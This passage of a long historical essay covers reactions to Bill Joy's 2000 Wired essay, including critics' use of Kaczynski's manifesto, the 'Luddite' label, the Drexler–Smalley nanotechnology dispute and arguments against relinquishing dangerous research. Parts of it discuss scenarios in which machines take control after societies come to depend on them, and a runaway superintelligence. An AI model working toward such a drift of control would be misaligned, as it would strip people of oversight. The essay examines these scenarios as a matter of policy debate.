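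Joy's treaties, inspections and professional oaths all require working governments and a working industry. Kaczynski wanted his followers to increase the stresses in industrial society until it was weak enough for a revolution, and then to destroy its factories and burn its technical books so that nobody could rebuild it. He advised them not to seek office, reasoning that if a green party won control of Congress, it would have to shrink the economy and voters would throw it out. He admitted that many people would die in a sudden breakdown, because the world could no longer feed its population without advanced technology. He also accepted the risk that dictators would dominate the world.

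Joy and Kaczynski disagree mainly about whether people can give up one technology and keep the others. Kaczynski thought they could not. He called modern technology "a unified, tightly organized system", and argued that anyone who tries to keep some of it will have to keep most of it. Joy's proposal makes sense only if Kaczynski was wrong.

Someone who accepts the passage would therefore arrive at Kaczynski's revolution only if they also believed that selective restraint is impossible, that freedom and dignity matter more than the lives a collapse would cost, and that a small group of revolutionaries could help to bring the collapse about and make it last. None of these claims is in the passage. Kaczynski wanted the revolution whether or not intelligent machines were developed, so it is odd to treat the forecast about them as the idea that leads to it. In the paragraph after the passage,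 he supposes that computer scientists fail to develop artificial intelligence, and he dislikes that future as well, because machines would still take over the simpler work and people would face ever greater demands to be trained, reliable and docile.

Anyone who agrees with Kaczynski's account of drift can no longer count on switching the machines off after whole economies have come to depend on them, or take comfort in the thought that machines do not desire power. Precautions therefore have to come early, but they need not include a halt. People could reserve some decisions for themselves and stay competent to make them, or they could try to build machines whose decisions would be good, as Yudkowsky's new institute hoped to do. One can also expect the change and not mind it, as Hillis did.

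### Guilt by association

Guilt by association means rejecting a claim or a person because of who else holds the claim. Used against Joy, the argument would be that he must want to destroy industrial society, as Kaczynski did, because both predict dependence on machines. This does not follow, because people can share a prediction and want quite different things. The same argument would make Moravec a revolutionary, since he shares the prediction too.

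Partial agreement with Kaczynski is also a respectable position among people who have studied him. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen concludes that Kaczynski raises several legitimate worries but is unconvincing as a whole, mainly because his standards almost automatically make technology bad and its absence good. Moen had to examine the arguments one at a time to reach that verdict, and people who rely on guilt by association avoid doing so.

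Still, a source's identity is fair evidence when readers have to take his word for something. If Kaczynski had reported a private conversation with a computer scientist, his crimes and his hatred of the profession would be good reasons to doubt him. His character matters much less here because readers can check the passage's reasoning. It still matters somewhat, because a forecast made of scenarios depends on which ones the forecaster thinks of. Kaczynski claimed to see "no plausible scenarios that are any more palatable" than the ones he described, but he wanted to bring the system down, which gave him a motive for not seeing them. Readers should therefore look harder for the futures he left out.

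Who holds a belief may also be evidence of what it tends to lead people to do, which would matter in deciding whether to spread it, even if it is true. If a large share of those who expected machines to take control went on to build bombs, a responsible writer would have to weigh this before repeating the prediction. But one bomber is very little evidence. The Washington Post sold about 1.2 million copies on the day it printed the manifesto, by Skrbina's count, and no wave of imitators followed.

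The encyclopaedia article *John Zerzan* mentions a Mexican group influenced by Kaczynski's bombing campaign, Individuals Tending Towards the Wild. Zerzan, an American anarchist who rejects industrial civilisation altogether, disapproved of the group, and in 2014 he said that he and Kaczynski, once his friend, were "not on terms anymore". He had also criticised an essay in which Kaczynski attacked anarchists like Zerzan for their picture of primitive life. If even Zerzan and Kaczynski did not share a cause, it is hard to assign Joy to Kaczynski's on the basis of three paragraphs.

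How a writer uses a source is usually better evidence of sympathy than the choice of source. Joy condemned the murders before he conceded anything to Kaczynski. Skrbina gives readers much more reason to wonder about his sympathies. He rightly insists that Kaczynski's arguments are no weaker for coming from a maximum-security cell, and he calls the bombings deplorable. But he also repeats, without comment, Kaczynski's story that visitors and the Forest Service had intruded on his life in the woods until he "began to defend himself". He sets out the argument that the technological system must end and calls its logic sound, though he allows that readers may challenge the premises.

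### What the quotation did for Joy

*Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, a March 2000 article in the British technology news site The Register, complained that unnamed "sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals" had seized on the Kaczynski extract, although Joy's thesis was about the risks of future technology. The article called Joy's essay a landmark and well worth reading. It also doubted that his inspections were practical or that a robotic world was possible in our lifetimes, so it was not defending him out of loyalty.

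Some critics misreported what Joy had agreed with. Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, wrongly wrote that Joy called his own concerns "New Luddite" thinking and found them well expressed in Kaczynski's manifesto. "The New Luddite Challenge" was the heading over the passage in Kurzweil's book, and Joy said in his essay that he was not a Luddite. He found merit in three of the manifesto's more than two hundred paragraphs.

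*Tidings of Joy (NOT)* (2000), an attack published on the website of the design writer James Woudhuysen, was fairer. It mentioned Joy's disgust at the murders and answered the passage on its merits, arguing that humanity had been growing more dependent on machines since ancient times, "and a good thing too". This is a reasonable reply to a general fear of dependence, but it is weaker against Kaczynski's actual argument, because a farmer who depends on a tractor still decides what to plant. When the site reposted the article years later to mark a television series about the Unabomber, a new preface described Joy's essay as containing "a friendly reference to the Unabomber" and left out his disgust, which the article itself still mentioned.

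Joy's standing does not seem to have suffered. *Tidings of Joy (NOT)* itself reports that the educationalist Howard Gardner called the essay courageous. According to Kilty, the magazine Brill's Content put Joy on its list of influential people in November 2000 because of the essay. Reiss, who interviewed Joy for Wired in 2003, introduced him as a "software god". The only harm Joy mentioned in that interview was that people online confused his words with Kaczynski's.

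The quotation probably brought Joy some extra readers, and it made his position easier to distort. He could have avoided the distortion by quoting only Moravec, whose prediction was at least as bleak. But Joy had advantages that few people had: his career and his friendship with Gelernter made it hard to present him as an enemy of computers. He came through it well, but that is weak evidence about what would have happened to an unknown programmer who praised the same passage on a mailing list.

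### Joy in Kaczynski's books

Kaczynski had planned for readers like Joy. He wanted the revolution to begin with a core of "intelligent, thoughtful and rational" people, because capable people would influence others, and he told his followers to address them calmly and never distort the facts. Joy was a famous computer scientist who saw merit in Kaczynski's reasoning, which made him very useful to this plan, whatever else he thought.

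The contents list of *The Road to Revolution*, the first English edition of Kaczynski's collected writings, printed in 400 copies, includes an afterword by Patrick Barriot called "Why the Future Needs Ted Kaczynski". Its title looks like an answer to the title of Joy's essay. Feral House, the American publisher of the enlarged 2010 edition, opened the book with a note saying that "technophiles" such as Kurzweil and Joy had expressed their regard for Kaczynski's writing, and quoted Joy as proof.

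Feral House had edited the quotation. Joy had seen some merit in the reasoning "in this single passage", but the publisher replaced those words with "[Kaczynski's writing]" in square brackets, so Joy appeared to recommend the whole book. It also left out Joy's condemnation of the murders. Kaczynski may not have been responsible, since he says in the same volume that he had no control over its promotion and expected to find some of it offensive.

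In his own foreword, Kaczynski used Joy more accurately. To show that expecting disaster from technological progress was not eccentric, he named Joy, the British Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, and the American judge Richard Posner as people who feared it. Joy and Rees had devoted their lives to technology, he argued, and would hardly fear it without good reason. This reverses guilt by association, using respectable names to make a claim look sounder. Joy was not an independent witness either, because the passage that had troubled him most in Kurzweil's book was Kaczynski's own, which the foreword doesn't mention.

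Kaczynski acknowledged that Joy was not on his side. He wrote that none of Joy, Rees and Posner was "by any stretch of the imagination radical", and that they worried mainly about physical disaster and about machines supplanting people, while he cared at least as much about human dignity. He cited them only for the claim that disaster was coming. His next claim was that only the collapse of technological society could prevent it. He knew of no conventionally published writer who had explicitly agreed with that, which he attributed to timidity.

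## The word "Luddite" and its effect on those it was applied to

In his Wired essay, Joy called Kaczynski "clearly a Luddite" and wrote of himself, "I am not a Luddite." He also defended two friends, Amory and Hunter Lovins, who had criticised genetically engineered crops. In November 1999, the New York Times had run a headline promising rice with built-in vitamin A, "Unless the Luddites win." Joy asked whether the Lovinses were Luddites and answered, "Certainly not." He never explained what made someone a Luddite, and neither did most of the people who soon applied the word to him.

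### Four things the word can mean

The word "Luddite" can mean someone who opposes a particular technology, technology in general, or economic growth, or someone who is ready to destroy machines. Joy fits some of these descriptions much better than others.

Joy wanted people to give up research that could lead to engineered plagues or self-copying machines. If opposing some technologies makes someone a Luddite, the word fits him, but it also fits President Nixon, who abandoned germ weapons that worked, and almost everybody else, because hardly anyone welcomes every possible weapon.

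The word usually suggests opposition to technology in general, which was not Joy's view. In denying that he was a Luddite, he cited the twenty years he had spent trying to make computers reliable and simple to use, and he believed in "the ability of great engineering to bring material progress". A career is imperfect evidence, because people change their minds, and Joy admitted that he might. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop this work if he came to believe that more reliable software made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine that day coming. But he would then be judging the consequences of one kind of work, which someone who rejected all technology would not need to do.

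The charge about economic growth is better founded. Joy wrote that people must find outlets for their creativity "beyond the culture of perpetual economic growth" and that their material needs are limited. Finney, writing to the extropians' mailing list, concluded that Joy "expects us to halt economic progress itself", and suggested that he give away his fortune and live for a few years as a subsistence farmer in Zaire. This exaggerated Joy's position, since he had called growth largely a blessing and objected to growth that was "unrestricted and undirected". Finney's separate complaint that Joy had ignored how slower growth would harm the poor is a better objection.

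Joy wanted treaties, inspectors and a professional oath, and nothing in his essay supports breaking machines. Kaczynski had killed the owner of a computer store. Yet people use "Luddite" for both men, so a speaker who has evidence only for its mildest meaning can use the word and leave listeners to think of the worst one.

Calling someone a Luddite gives listeners some information about that person if the critic says which meaning he intends. Someone who rejects all technology will find fault with any new machine, so his objection to a particular one is weak evidence against it, and people should check his facts more carefully. But whether he is a Luddite has no bearing on whether a plague could escape from a laboratory, or whether machines more intelligent than people would be safe.

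The best argument for taking the label "Luddite" seriously is that people have predicted disaster from a great many inventions and have usually been wrong, so another such prediction is unlikely to be right before anyone examines the evidence for it. That is a fair reason to demand strong evidence from someone like Joy, but not to ignore the evidence he offers. Experience is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to record that a prediction of it had come true.

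### The extropians' first reactions

The extropians began discussing the essay on the day it reached the news-stands. In the first message, *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Smith (2000) was surprised to find the essay very thoughtful, having expected another shallow Wired article. Late that evening, John Clark started a second discussion, *Luddites are everywhere!* (Clark, 2000). He wrote that Joy had expressed "sympathy for the ideas if not the methods" of Kaczynski and had then advised limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Clark called this "pretty standard Luddite stuff". He found it bizarre only because Joy had written it, and a little sad to see in the heart of Silicon Valley.

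Clark did not accuse Joy of approving of the bombs. But his phrase "the ideas" covers much more than the three paragraphs in which Joy had seen some merit, and he mentioned Kaczynski before Joy. The day before, in the Washington Post, Joel Garreau had also been struck most by who wrote the essay, because the warning came "not from a critic of technology" but from a man who had invented much of it. Garreau treated Joy's career as a reason to pay attention to him, while Clark treated it as a reason for regret.

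At least five people replied within seventeen hours, and several copied Clark's paragraph above their own messages, repeating its reference to the Unabomber. Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, had not yet read the essay. He and Joy both belonged to a private Wired mailing list, where, More reported, Charles Platt had criticised the magazine for publishing it. More offered to pass on the extropians' questions and criticisms to Joy.

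The economist Robin Hanson thought Joy's essay was a sermon and compared him to a "grumpy grandpa" who disinherits his grandson for turning out too different. Yet Hanson also objected to the use of Kaczynski, asking, "Why must a person who does evil things be wrong about everything?" He found it curious that people were shocked to agree with something Kaczynski had written, and asked whether they would be equally shocked if Kaczynski had written that the sun would rise tomorrow.

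Ken Clements was much more pleased. He thought the essay was very well written and expected it to be "a watershed event". For him, its most important message to the public was "This Stuff is Real." Joy might doubt Drexler's safeguards, but he fully accepted that molecular nanotechnology was coming and took Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power seriously. For years the extropians had discussed such things mostly among themselves, and now the chief scientist of a large computer company agreed that they were possible. Clements expected trouble from the publicity, but called it "a coming of age for the concepts we care about".

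Clements did not want to relinquish any technology. He argued that species come and go, that humans would have to modify themselves to reach the stars, and that nobody controlled technology anyway. He therefore welcomed newspaper coverage of Joy's warning, as long as nobody acted on Joy's proposal.

Another member, writing as Zero Powers, came closer to Joy's position. He said he was as much in favour of far-out technology as anyone on the list, but he shared Joy's concern. He was not confident in Drexler's defences, and he disliked Kurzweil's odds of survival, which he took to be about 50 percent. He compared the decision to a coin flip in which heads would bring immortality and unlimited wealth and tails "global sterilization", and wrote that he needed more convincing before he would vote to flip the coin.

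Zero Powers partly agreed with Joy in front of the other members, despite a title with "Luddites" in it. But his name looks like a pseudonym, and he asked only for more debate, so his message is weak evidence about what consequences a well-known extropian would have faced for supporting relinquishment under his own name.

### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a public symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Joy sat on the panel with Kurzweil, Moravec, Kevin Kelly of Wired, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza, and Frank Drake, who searched for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations.

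Clements told the extropians afterwards that Hofstadter had admitted to stacking the panel by inviting nobody from "the anti-technology movement", and added that Joy "made up that whole side". Mike Linksvayer, who had also been there, objected that the people Hofstadter had left out were those who think only a living brain can be intelligent, which is "quite different from believing that technology is bad". Joy seemed to think that some technology was bad, but he did not seem to think that only a living brain can be intelligent.

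Linksvayer heard two separate debates. In one, Kurzweil and Moravec expected machines to reach human intelligence quickly, while Holland and Koza expected it to take much longer. In the other, Joy argued for relinquishment against Merkle and Moravec. By this account Joy was not alone, since Koza gave him some support, though Kurzweil gave some to his opponents.

Linksvayer's correction is more believable because he disliked Joy's performance. He thought many of Joy's concerns were valid, but that Joy's "scaremonger/authoritarian approach" looked like a bid for fame. He also criticized Merkle, whose side he took, for making wisecracks and not even trying to answer Joy's points.

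An unsigned report by a third audience member, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, partly supports both men. It says Hofstadter had told the audience that he did not want a debate on whether AIs could be conscious, which fits Linksvayer's explanation of whom Hofstadter had left out. The writer also thought that everyone on the panel was optimistic about the future. Joy was not an opponent of technology, but he was put in that role, "sort of cast as the evangelizing nay-sayer".

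Late in the afternoon Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy announced that he was giving up all work on software and hardware because it might harm the world. Everyone laughed, including the report's writer, who noticed that Joy looked hurt. The joke depends on the assumption that giving up some research means giving up all of it. Clements seriously made the same assumption two days later, in a message to the list that described technology as a whole system of ideas that was using humanity to advance itself and said that Joy "wants us to stop". Kurzweil did, however, tell the audience about half an hour after his joke that pursuing absolutely all research at full speed was probably naive, and that some caution was probably wise.

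Other opponents attributed Joy's worry to his feelings. In organism.earth's transcript of the talks, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, a speaker who is evidently Moravec says that people's apprehension about the future comes largely from "a fear of change". Myhrvold had said much the same to the New York Times, and Hanson's grumpy grandfather also fears change. This may well be true of many people, but someone who fears change can still be right about a particular change. Moravec at least went on to argue that society would develop defences. He mentioned Kaczynski only as proof that people can misuse technology, much as Joy had.

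Accounts differ on how the audience received Joy. The Integrity Papers put the crowd at 700 to 800 and described it as drawn to Merkle's promise of unlimited goods, so that Joy's views became a "relative nuisance". Salon, which seems to have covered the same event, had called the crowd receptive. Both may be right, since people gathered round Joy in the hallway for most of an hour afterwards. Joy faced some ridicule, but the extropians did not shun him. More was planning a web page about the symposium and invited Joy and the other panellists to add rebuttals and comments.

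### Smalley's charge against Drexler

Drexler had described the dangers of nanotechnology long before Joy did, but had never asked anyone to give it up. In 2003 Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, nevertheless accused him of frightening children. Smalley had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 and was one of the main advocates of a national programme of nanotechnology research. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced four letters between the two men in Chemical & Engineering News. He wrote that Smalley had scientific objections to Drexler's ideas but also believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for the field. Baum cited Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) as notable examples of such talk.

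Most of the exchange is about chemistry. Drexler's assemblers were supposed to build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. Smalley had argued in Scientific American in 2001 that this would take many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside living cells, work without them. Smalley then asked what would do the enzymes' work. Known enzymes need water, and nothing that is unstable in water can be made in it, which rules out steel and silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", only computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices. Smalley was not satisfied, because he thought pushing two molecules together would seldom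 produce the desired reaction.

Drexler suspected that Smalley was calling assemblers impossible to protect research funding, and quoted him as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology. Drexler warned that such reassurance would eventually fail and leave Smalley's colleagues facing "a destructive backlash".

In the last letter, Smalley described a talk he had given to about 700 pupils at schools in the Houston area. Hundreds of them had written essays beforehand on why they were "nanogeeks", and he had read the best thirty. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, he wrote, and most were deeply worried about what would happen as these spread around the world. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. He hoped other chemists would help him show children that "there will be no such monster".

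Thirty prize essays are a small and unusual sample. Smalley did not ask where the pupils had got the idea, and some of them may have got it from Crichton. The accusation also adds nothing to his argument. He was kind to tell the children that what they feared was impossible if he was right about the chemistry, but if he was wrong, they had good reason to worry and Drexler could hardly be blamed for mentioning the danger.

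It is harder to say how much the association with alarm hurt Drexler. The Foresight Institute, his own organisation, maintained that Smalley had tried to dismiss Joy's concerns because he feared for government funding. Foresight was not neutral, but Baum's introduction suggests the same. A blog post, *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003), argued that government and business had embraced Smalley's view because it was more convenient, not because anyone had carefully compared the science. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that Smalley had abandoned scientific reasoning for an emotional appeal, but found "a kernel of truth" in the charge against Drexler, since he had been warning of the risks for years.

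Drexler himself complained that the belief that his machines were infeasible had held back American work on them. But Smalley had raised real technical objections, which might have been enough for officials who knew nothing about frightened children. So the exchange cannot show how much Drexler lost through alarm and how much through doubts about his chemistry.

Neither Drexler nor Smalley used the word "Luddite" in their exchange, and it would have been absurd to apply it to Drexler. He told Smalley that the danger of abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies "imperative", and that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament. The exchange showed anyone following it that describing a danger in public was enough to be accused of scaremongering, even for someone who wanted the research to go faster.

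### The Luddite Award

Twelve years later the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, applied the word to people who warned about AI. It had created an annual Luddite Award for what it considered the worst anti-technology ideas and policies. The first, for 2014, went to state governments that had stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, according to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*. On 21 December 2015 ITIF (2015) published ten nominations for that year's award and asked the public to vote. "Alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse were first on the list, which also included California's governor, for vetoing radio chips in driving licences, and the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels. The announcement named the physicist Stephen Hawking twice, once among the alarmists with Elon Musk and once among the people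 who wanted to ban "killer robots".

Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015) quoted ITIF's definition of a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". This mild sense of the word, opposition to a particular technology, would cover Joy but not obviously Musk, who was paying for AI research. In its own report, ITIF went well beyond this definition. It argued that neo-Luddites no longer carry sledgehammers but have "something much more powerful: bad ideas", and that they want a world largely free of risk and innovation. A governor who vetoes one kind of driving licence probably does not want that.

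The alarmists won with 27 percent of the vote. When ITIF (2016) announced the result, its president, Robert Atkinson, said "No, of course not" to the question of whether Musk and Hawking were personally Luddites, and called them pioneers of science and technology. He still complained that they had "given aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in society, and that their talk of doom would frighten policymakers and reduce support for AI research. That could be a serious objection if their warnings were false, but if the warnings were true, their appeal to opponents of technology would be a poor reason to keep quiet.

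The AI safety advocates Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark had already replied on Christmas Eve. Russell was a co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, and Tegmark, a physicist, was president of the Future of Life Institute, which worked on the dangers of powerful technologies. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had signed open letters in favour of beneficial AI and against autonomous weapons. They added that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founders of computer science and control theory, had also thought that superhuman machines could be a problem. If Turing, Wiener, Bill Gates and Musk were all Luddites, they wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning".

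They also answered Atkinson on funding, pointing out that AI had attracted more investment than ever since the debate about its dangers intensified, including a billion dollars for the new company OpenAI, partly from Musk. This was good evidence that the warnings had not scared investors away, though it can't show what investors would have done without the warnings.

Russell and Tegmark wrote that the goal of their movement was "not to slow down AI research" but to ensure that it could continue. They did not argue that it is sometimes right to hold back AI as a whole. They did defend a ban on one use of it, offensive autonomous weapons, and compared this with the bans on biological and chemical weapons, which had left biology and chemistry flourishing. Their denial that they wanted to slow research may simply have been true, since both supported a programme of safety research and neither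 was asking for a halt. It was also the easiest answer to give someone who had just called them Luddites, and it is unclear from the reply whether the insult influenced it.

Gizmodo defended the signatories on the grounds that they had asked for responsible oversight so that society would benefit from AI. TechCentral's *If Elon Musk is a Luddite, count me in* (2015), republished from The Conversation, noted that Musk's company SpaceX had launched a rocket and landed it safely on the day of the nomination. Of these replies, only the ACM Ubiquity article, whose title includes "Not all innovation is good", challenged the assumption behind the prize. Musk's rockets show that he does not hate technology, but a warning about AI from a less famous critic without such achievements would be no less likely to be true.

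### Accepting the name

Another reply is that the Luddites were right. The journalist Brian Merchant defends the original machine-breakers and accepts the name, as Glendinning and Sale did in the 1990s. Fortune (2023) gave the usual argument for this view, that the original Luddites were skilled users of the textile machinery of their time who quarrelled with wealthy industrialists, not with technology.

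On this account, the common use of the word is almost backwards. Weavers who smashed power looms did not oppose technology in general, whereas people now use "Luddite" for someone who can't send an emoji and has never broken a machine. The defence also lets people ask who gains from a machine and who is harmed by it without first proving that they love machines. That question is fair to ask about AI, as it was about the machines of 1811.

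The original Luddites broke machines, and a person who takes their name has to explain what he thinks of that. Their grievance also doesn't match Joy's very well, because although he shared some of their suspicion of owners, he feared an engineered plague that would kill the owners too.

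## The arguments against relinquishment

By 7 May 2000, Max More had answered Joy's Wired essay at length in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He opposed relinquishment on two grounds, that it could not work and that it was "ethically appalling". He left a third for later, that it would lead to authoritarian control and still fail. More mentions neither Luddites nor Kaczynski, but he is rude in other ways, comparing relinquishment to the fantasies of "the most blinkered hippies of the '60s" and hoping that Joy would never become the Neville Chamberlain of new technology.

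Max More began by complaining that someone as influential as Joy ought to study earlier thinking "before scaring a public already unreasonably afraid" of genetic engineering and other advanced technologies. More was right that Joy had never contacted the Extropy Institute. But he also claimed that Joy showed no sign of having read the people who had worked on these issues, although Joy had quoted Drexler, Moravec and Kurzweil at length. By calling the public's fear unreasonable, More assumed that the dangers were small, which he still had to show. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who also thought that futurologists were "scaring people to death". Pinker was referring to visions of merging with computers and designing children from a catalogue, so his complaint applies at least as well to More as to Joy.

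On 18 May the institute sent a press release to various media, which More (2000) copied to the mailing list as *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*. It opens "Bill Joy would have us give up our future" and lists Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More among those who had joined the rebuttal. In his essay More had warned that holding back would shift power "into the hands of the destroyers", which he toned down to "dangerous hands" in the release. So the extropians were willing to campaign in public in 2000, but for faster development.

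More also left an admission about AI out of the press release. In the Extropy Institute essay he called genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and "runaway artificial intelligence". He thought people had paid less attention to the danger from AI, perhaps because AI seemed to move further away with every step towards it, and he granted "that we must continue to address this issue". He wanted more thought about how to limit a runaway superintelligence. But he thought trying to prevent AI was futile, and proposed that people absorb each advance into their bodies and organisations until the machines "become part of us". He gave no reason to think people could absorb the machines as fast as the machines improved. Still, he had said under his own name that AI might run out of control, so fear of sounding like Joy had not kept him quiet about the danger.

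### Only the careful would stop

More's main practical objection was that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with enormous medical, economic and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so they could hardly stop every company and hidden group from working on GNR. Without universal agreement, only responsible people would give up the technologies, leaving the most powerful tools to everyone else. More concluded that "unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament" and that open societies should speed up. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, added that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

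Joy's favourite precedent seems at first to prove this. According to CISSM's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme at the end of 1971, just as the United States was destroying its own stocks. Britain's draft of the treaty included on-site verification, but the Americans and Soviets removed it.

The Soviets may not have been taking advantage of American restraint, however, because they may not have believed in it. A book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, describes an American deception campaign of the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret germ weapons programme. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never really stopped.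 Leitenberg and Zilinskas also found that a Soviet bomblet closely resembled one in American documents declassified in the 1970s. This supports Joy's case, since nobody could have copied a weapon that the United States had never designed. But the United States lost little power by giving up germ weapons, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, whereas a country that gave up AI might lose a great deal.

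Scientists have also come close to universal agreement at least once since Joy wrote. Mirror bacteria would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe, including several who had been trying to create mirror bacteria, agree that nobody should. A team writing for Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had that aim. So More was too sweeping when he wrote that people "do not and will not agree" to hold back. But he was talking about technologies with massive benefits, and mirror bacteria seem to have hardly any. Even in this easy case, scientists have not done everything campaigners wanted. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*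 the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady says he is disappointed that one did not follow immediately.

Under partial relinquishment, careful developers stop while careless ones carry on. Some danger disappears because fewer people are doing the work, making mistakes and publishing results that others can copy, but the remaining work becomes more dangerous because careless developers take the lead and fewer careful people are building defences. Partial relinquishment makes people safer only if the first effect is larger than the second.

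Suppose that without any relinquishment the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent. A future with all the new technology is worth 100, a future in which it comes later is worth 98, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. These figures are invented, but they show how the two numbers interact. If *a* is the share of the danger that relinquishment removes, and *b* is the proportional increase in what is left, then

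chance of catastrophe = 20% × (1 − *a*) × (1 + *b*)

and the expected value of partial relinquishment is 98 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

| Danger removed (*a*) | Increase in what is left (*b*) | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relinquishment | – | 20.0% | 80.0 |
| 30% | 20% | 16.8% | 81.5 |
| 30% | 60% | 22.4% | 76.0 |
| 60% | 60% | 12.8% | 85.5 |
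| 10% | 20% | 21.6% | 76.8 |

If relinquishment removes 30 percent of the danger, it makes people safer as long as the shift of power increases the remaining danger by less than about 43 percent. For relinquishment to be worth the delay as well, that increase must be less than about 31 percent. More was sure that the shift of power would outweigh any gain, but neither he nor Joy estimated how much danger relinquishment would remove or how much the shift would add. The starting risk of 20 percent does not affect whether the danger rises or falls, so Joy could not have answered More by quoting Leslie's estimate of the risk of extinction.

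The shift of power should matter most for a technology that gives its owner control over other people, as AI might. A careless developer would gain little by being the first to build a self-copying machine that would kill everyone, including its maker, so the shift should matter less in that case.

### Whether defences need the same research

Much also depends on whether careful people can build defences without doing the dangerous work. In More's view, they could not. He wrote that only "the most advanced technological knowledge" offered any hope of defence against attacks and accidents. Kurzweil likewise wanted "immune" responses designed for each technology, and he used computer viruses as a test case. When they first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through, but programmers developed defences. Kurzweil put the damage at much less than a tenth of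 one percent of the benefit of computers.

He admitted that computer viruses do not usually kill anyone, but he thought this made his case stronger. Because the viruses are not deadly, more people release them, and society puts far less effort into stopping them than it would put into stopping a lethal threat. He was probably right about the effort, but programmers improved their defences by studying many infections that did limited harm. Doctors could not learn that way from an engineered plague that succeeded at the first attempt.

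Kurzweil argued that the benefits and dangers of technology are hard to separate, and quoted "one observer" who used medicine as an example of why people cannot keep only the good parts. The observer was Kaczynski, whom Kurzweil again named only afterwards. Kurzweil called Kaczynski's tactics deplorable and thought he had misjudged the balance of good and harm, but agreed that the two were deeply entangled. Joy had quoted Kaczynski with partial approval in arguing for relinquishment, and Kurzweil evidently did not think that doing the same would ruin his case against it.

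The passage conflicts with Kurzweil's own position, though, because he also wanted people to give up certain dangerous designs, which they could not do if technology were all or nothing. People must judge case by case whether a defence needs a particular piece of dangerous research. In 2012 scientists published methods for making two strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air. Supporters of such research expected it to help with surveillance and pandemic preparation. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, argued that these benefits "have yet to materialize while the significant risks remain". Their commentary takes one side of a heated dispute, and the benefits may still come, but it gives some reason to doubt that defenders always need the riskiest experiments. Bostrom later generalised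 this kind of sorting into a proposal to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones.

### Surveillance

Enforcing a ban on certain kinds of knowledge would require extensive surveillance. A long critique posted to the extropians' list on 14 March 2000, which recommended subsistence farming to Joy, raised this objection before More did. (The archived copy is unsigned, so it may not be Finney's.) Its writer took Joy's word "transparency" to mean "universal monitoring" and complained that he had not discussed its dangers. Joy had foreseen resistance to the loss of privacy, but he did not consider what a government might do with so much power over research. More based his answer on history, since those who wanted to limit knowledge had burned books and put science under state control.

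The alternatives to relinquishment also involve surveillance, which is a difficulty for both critics. Kurzweil's list of protections included regulators and "computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement organizations". He pointed out that intelligence agencies were already using software to pick words out of large numbers of telephone calls, and he expected hard choices between privacy and safety. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange of letters, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos disagreed with Kurzweil about most things but accepted this list.

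If every college laboratory can make a plague, as Kurzweil expected, the police will have to watch a very large number of people. Inspectors might have less to do if only a few laboratories had the equipment. Relinquishment could therefore require less surveillance than free development for technologies that need distinctive tools, but more for those that anyone can pursue on an ordinary computer. Neither Joy nor his critics made this comparison.

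### Deaths from delay

More made the moral case against delay in the second half of his essay. Billions of people were suffering from illness, hunger and injury, he wrote, and genetic engineering, nanotechnology and links between bodies and machines offered solutions. He objected that Joy would stop this work even though implants were helping people regain their hearing or sight. Kurzweil asked whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that scientists were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the technology.

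More went further and described ageing as the "serial extinction of humanity", one person at a time. He argued that people find ageing natural only because it has always happened, and that later generations would look back on this complacency with horror. He wondered why crowds gathered to protest against genetically modified crops but never to demand faster research into ageing.

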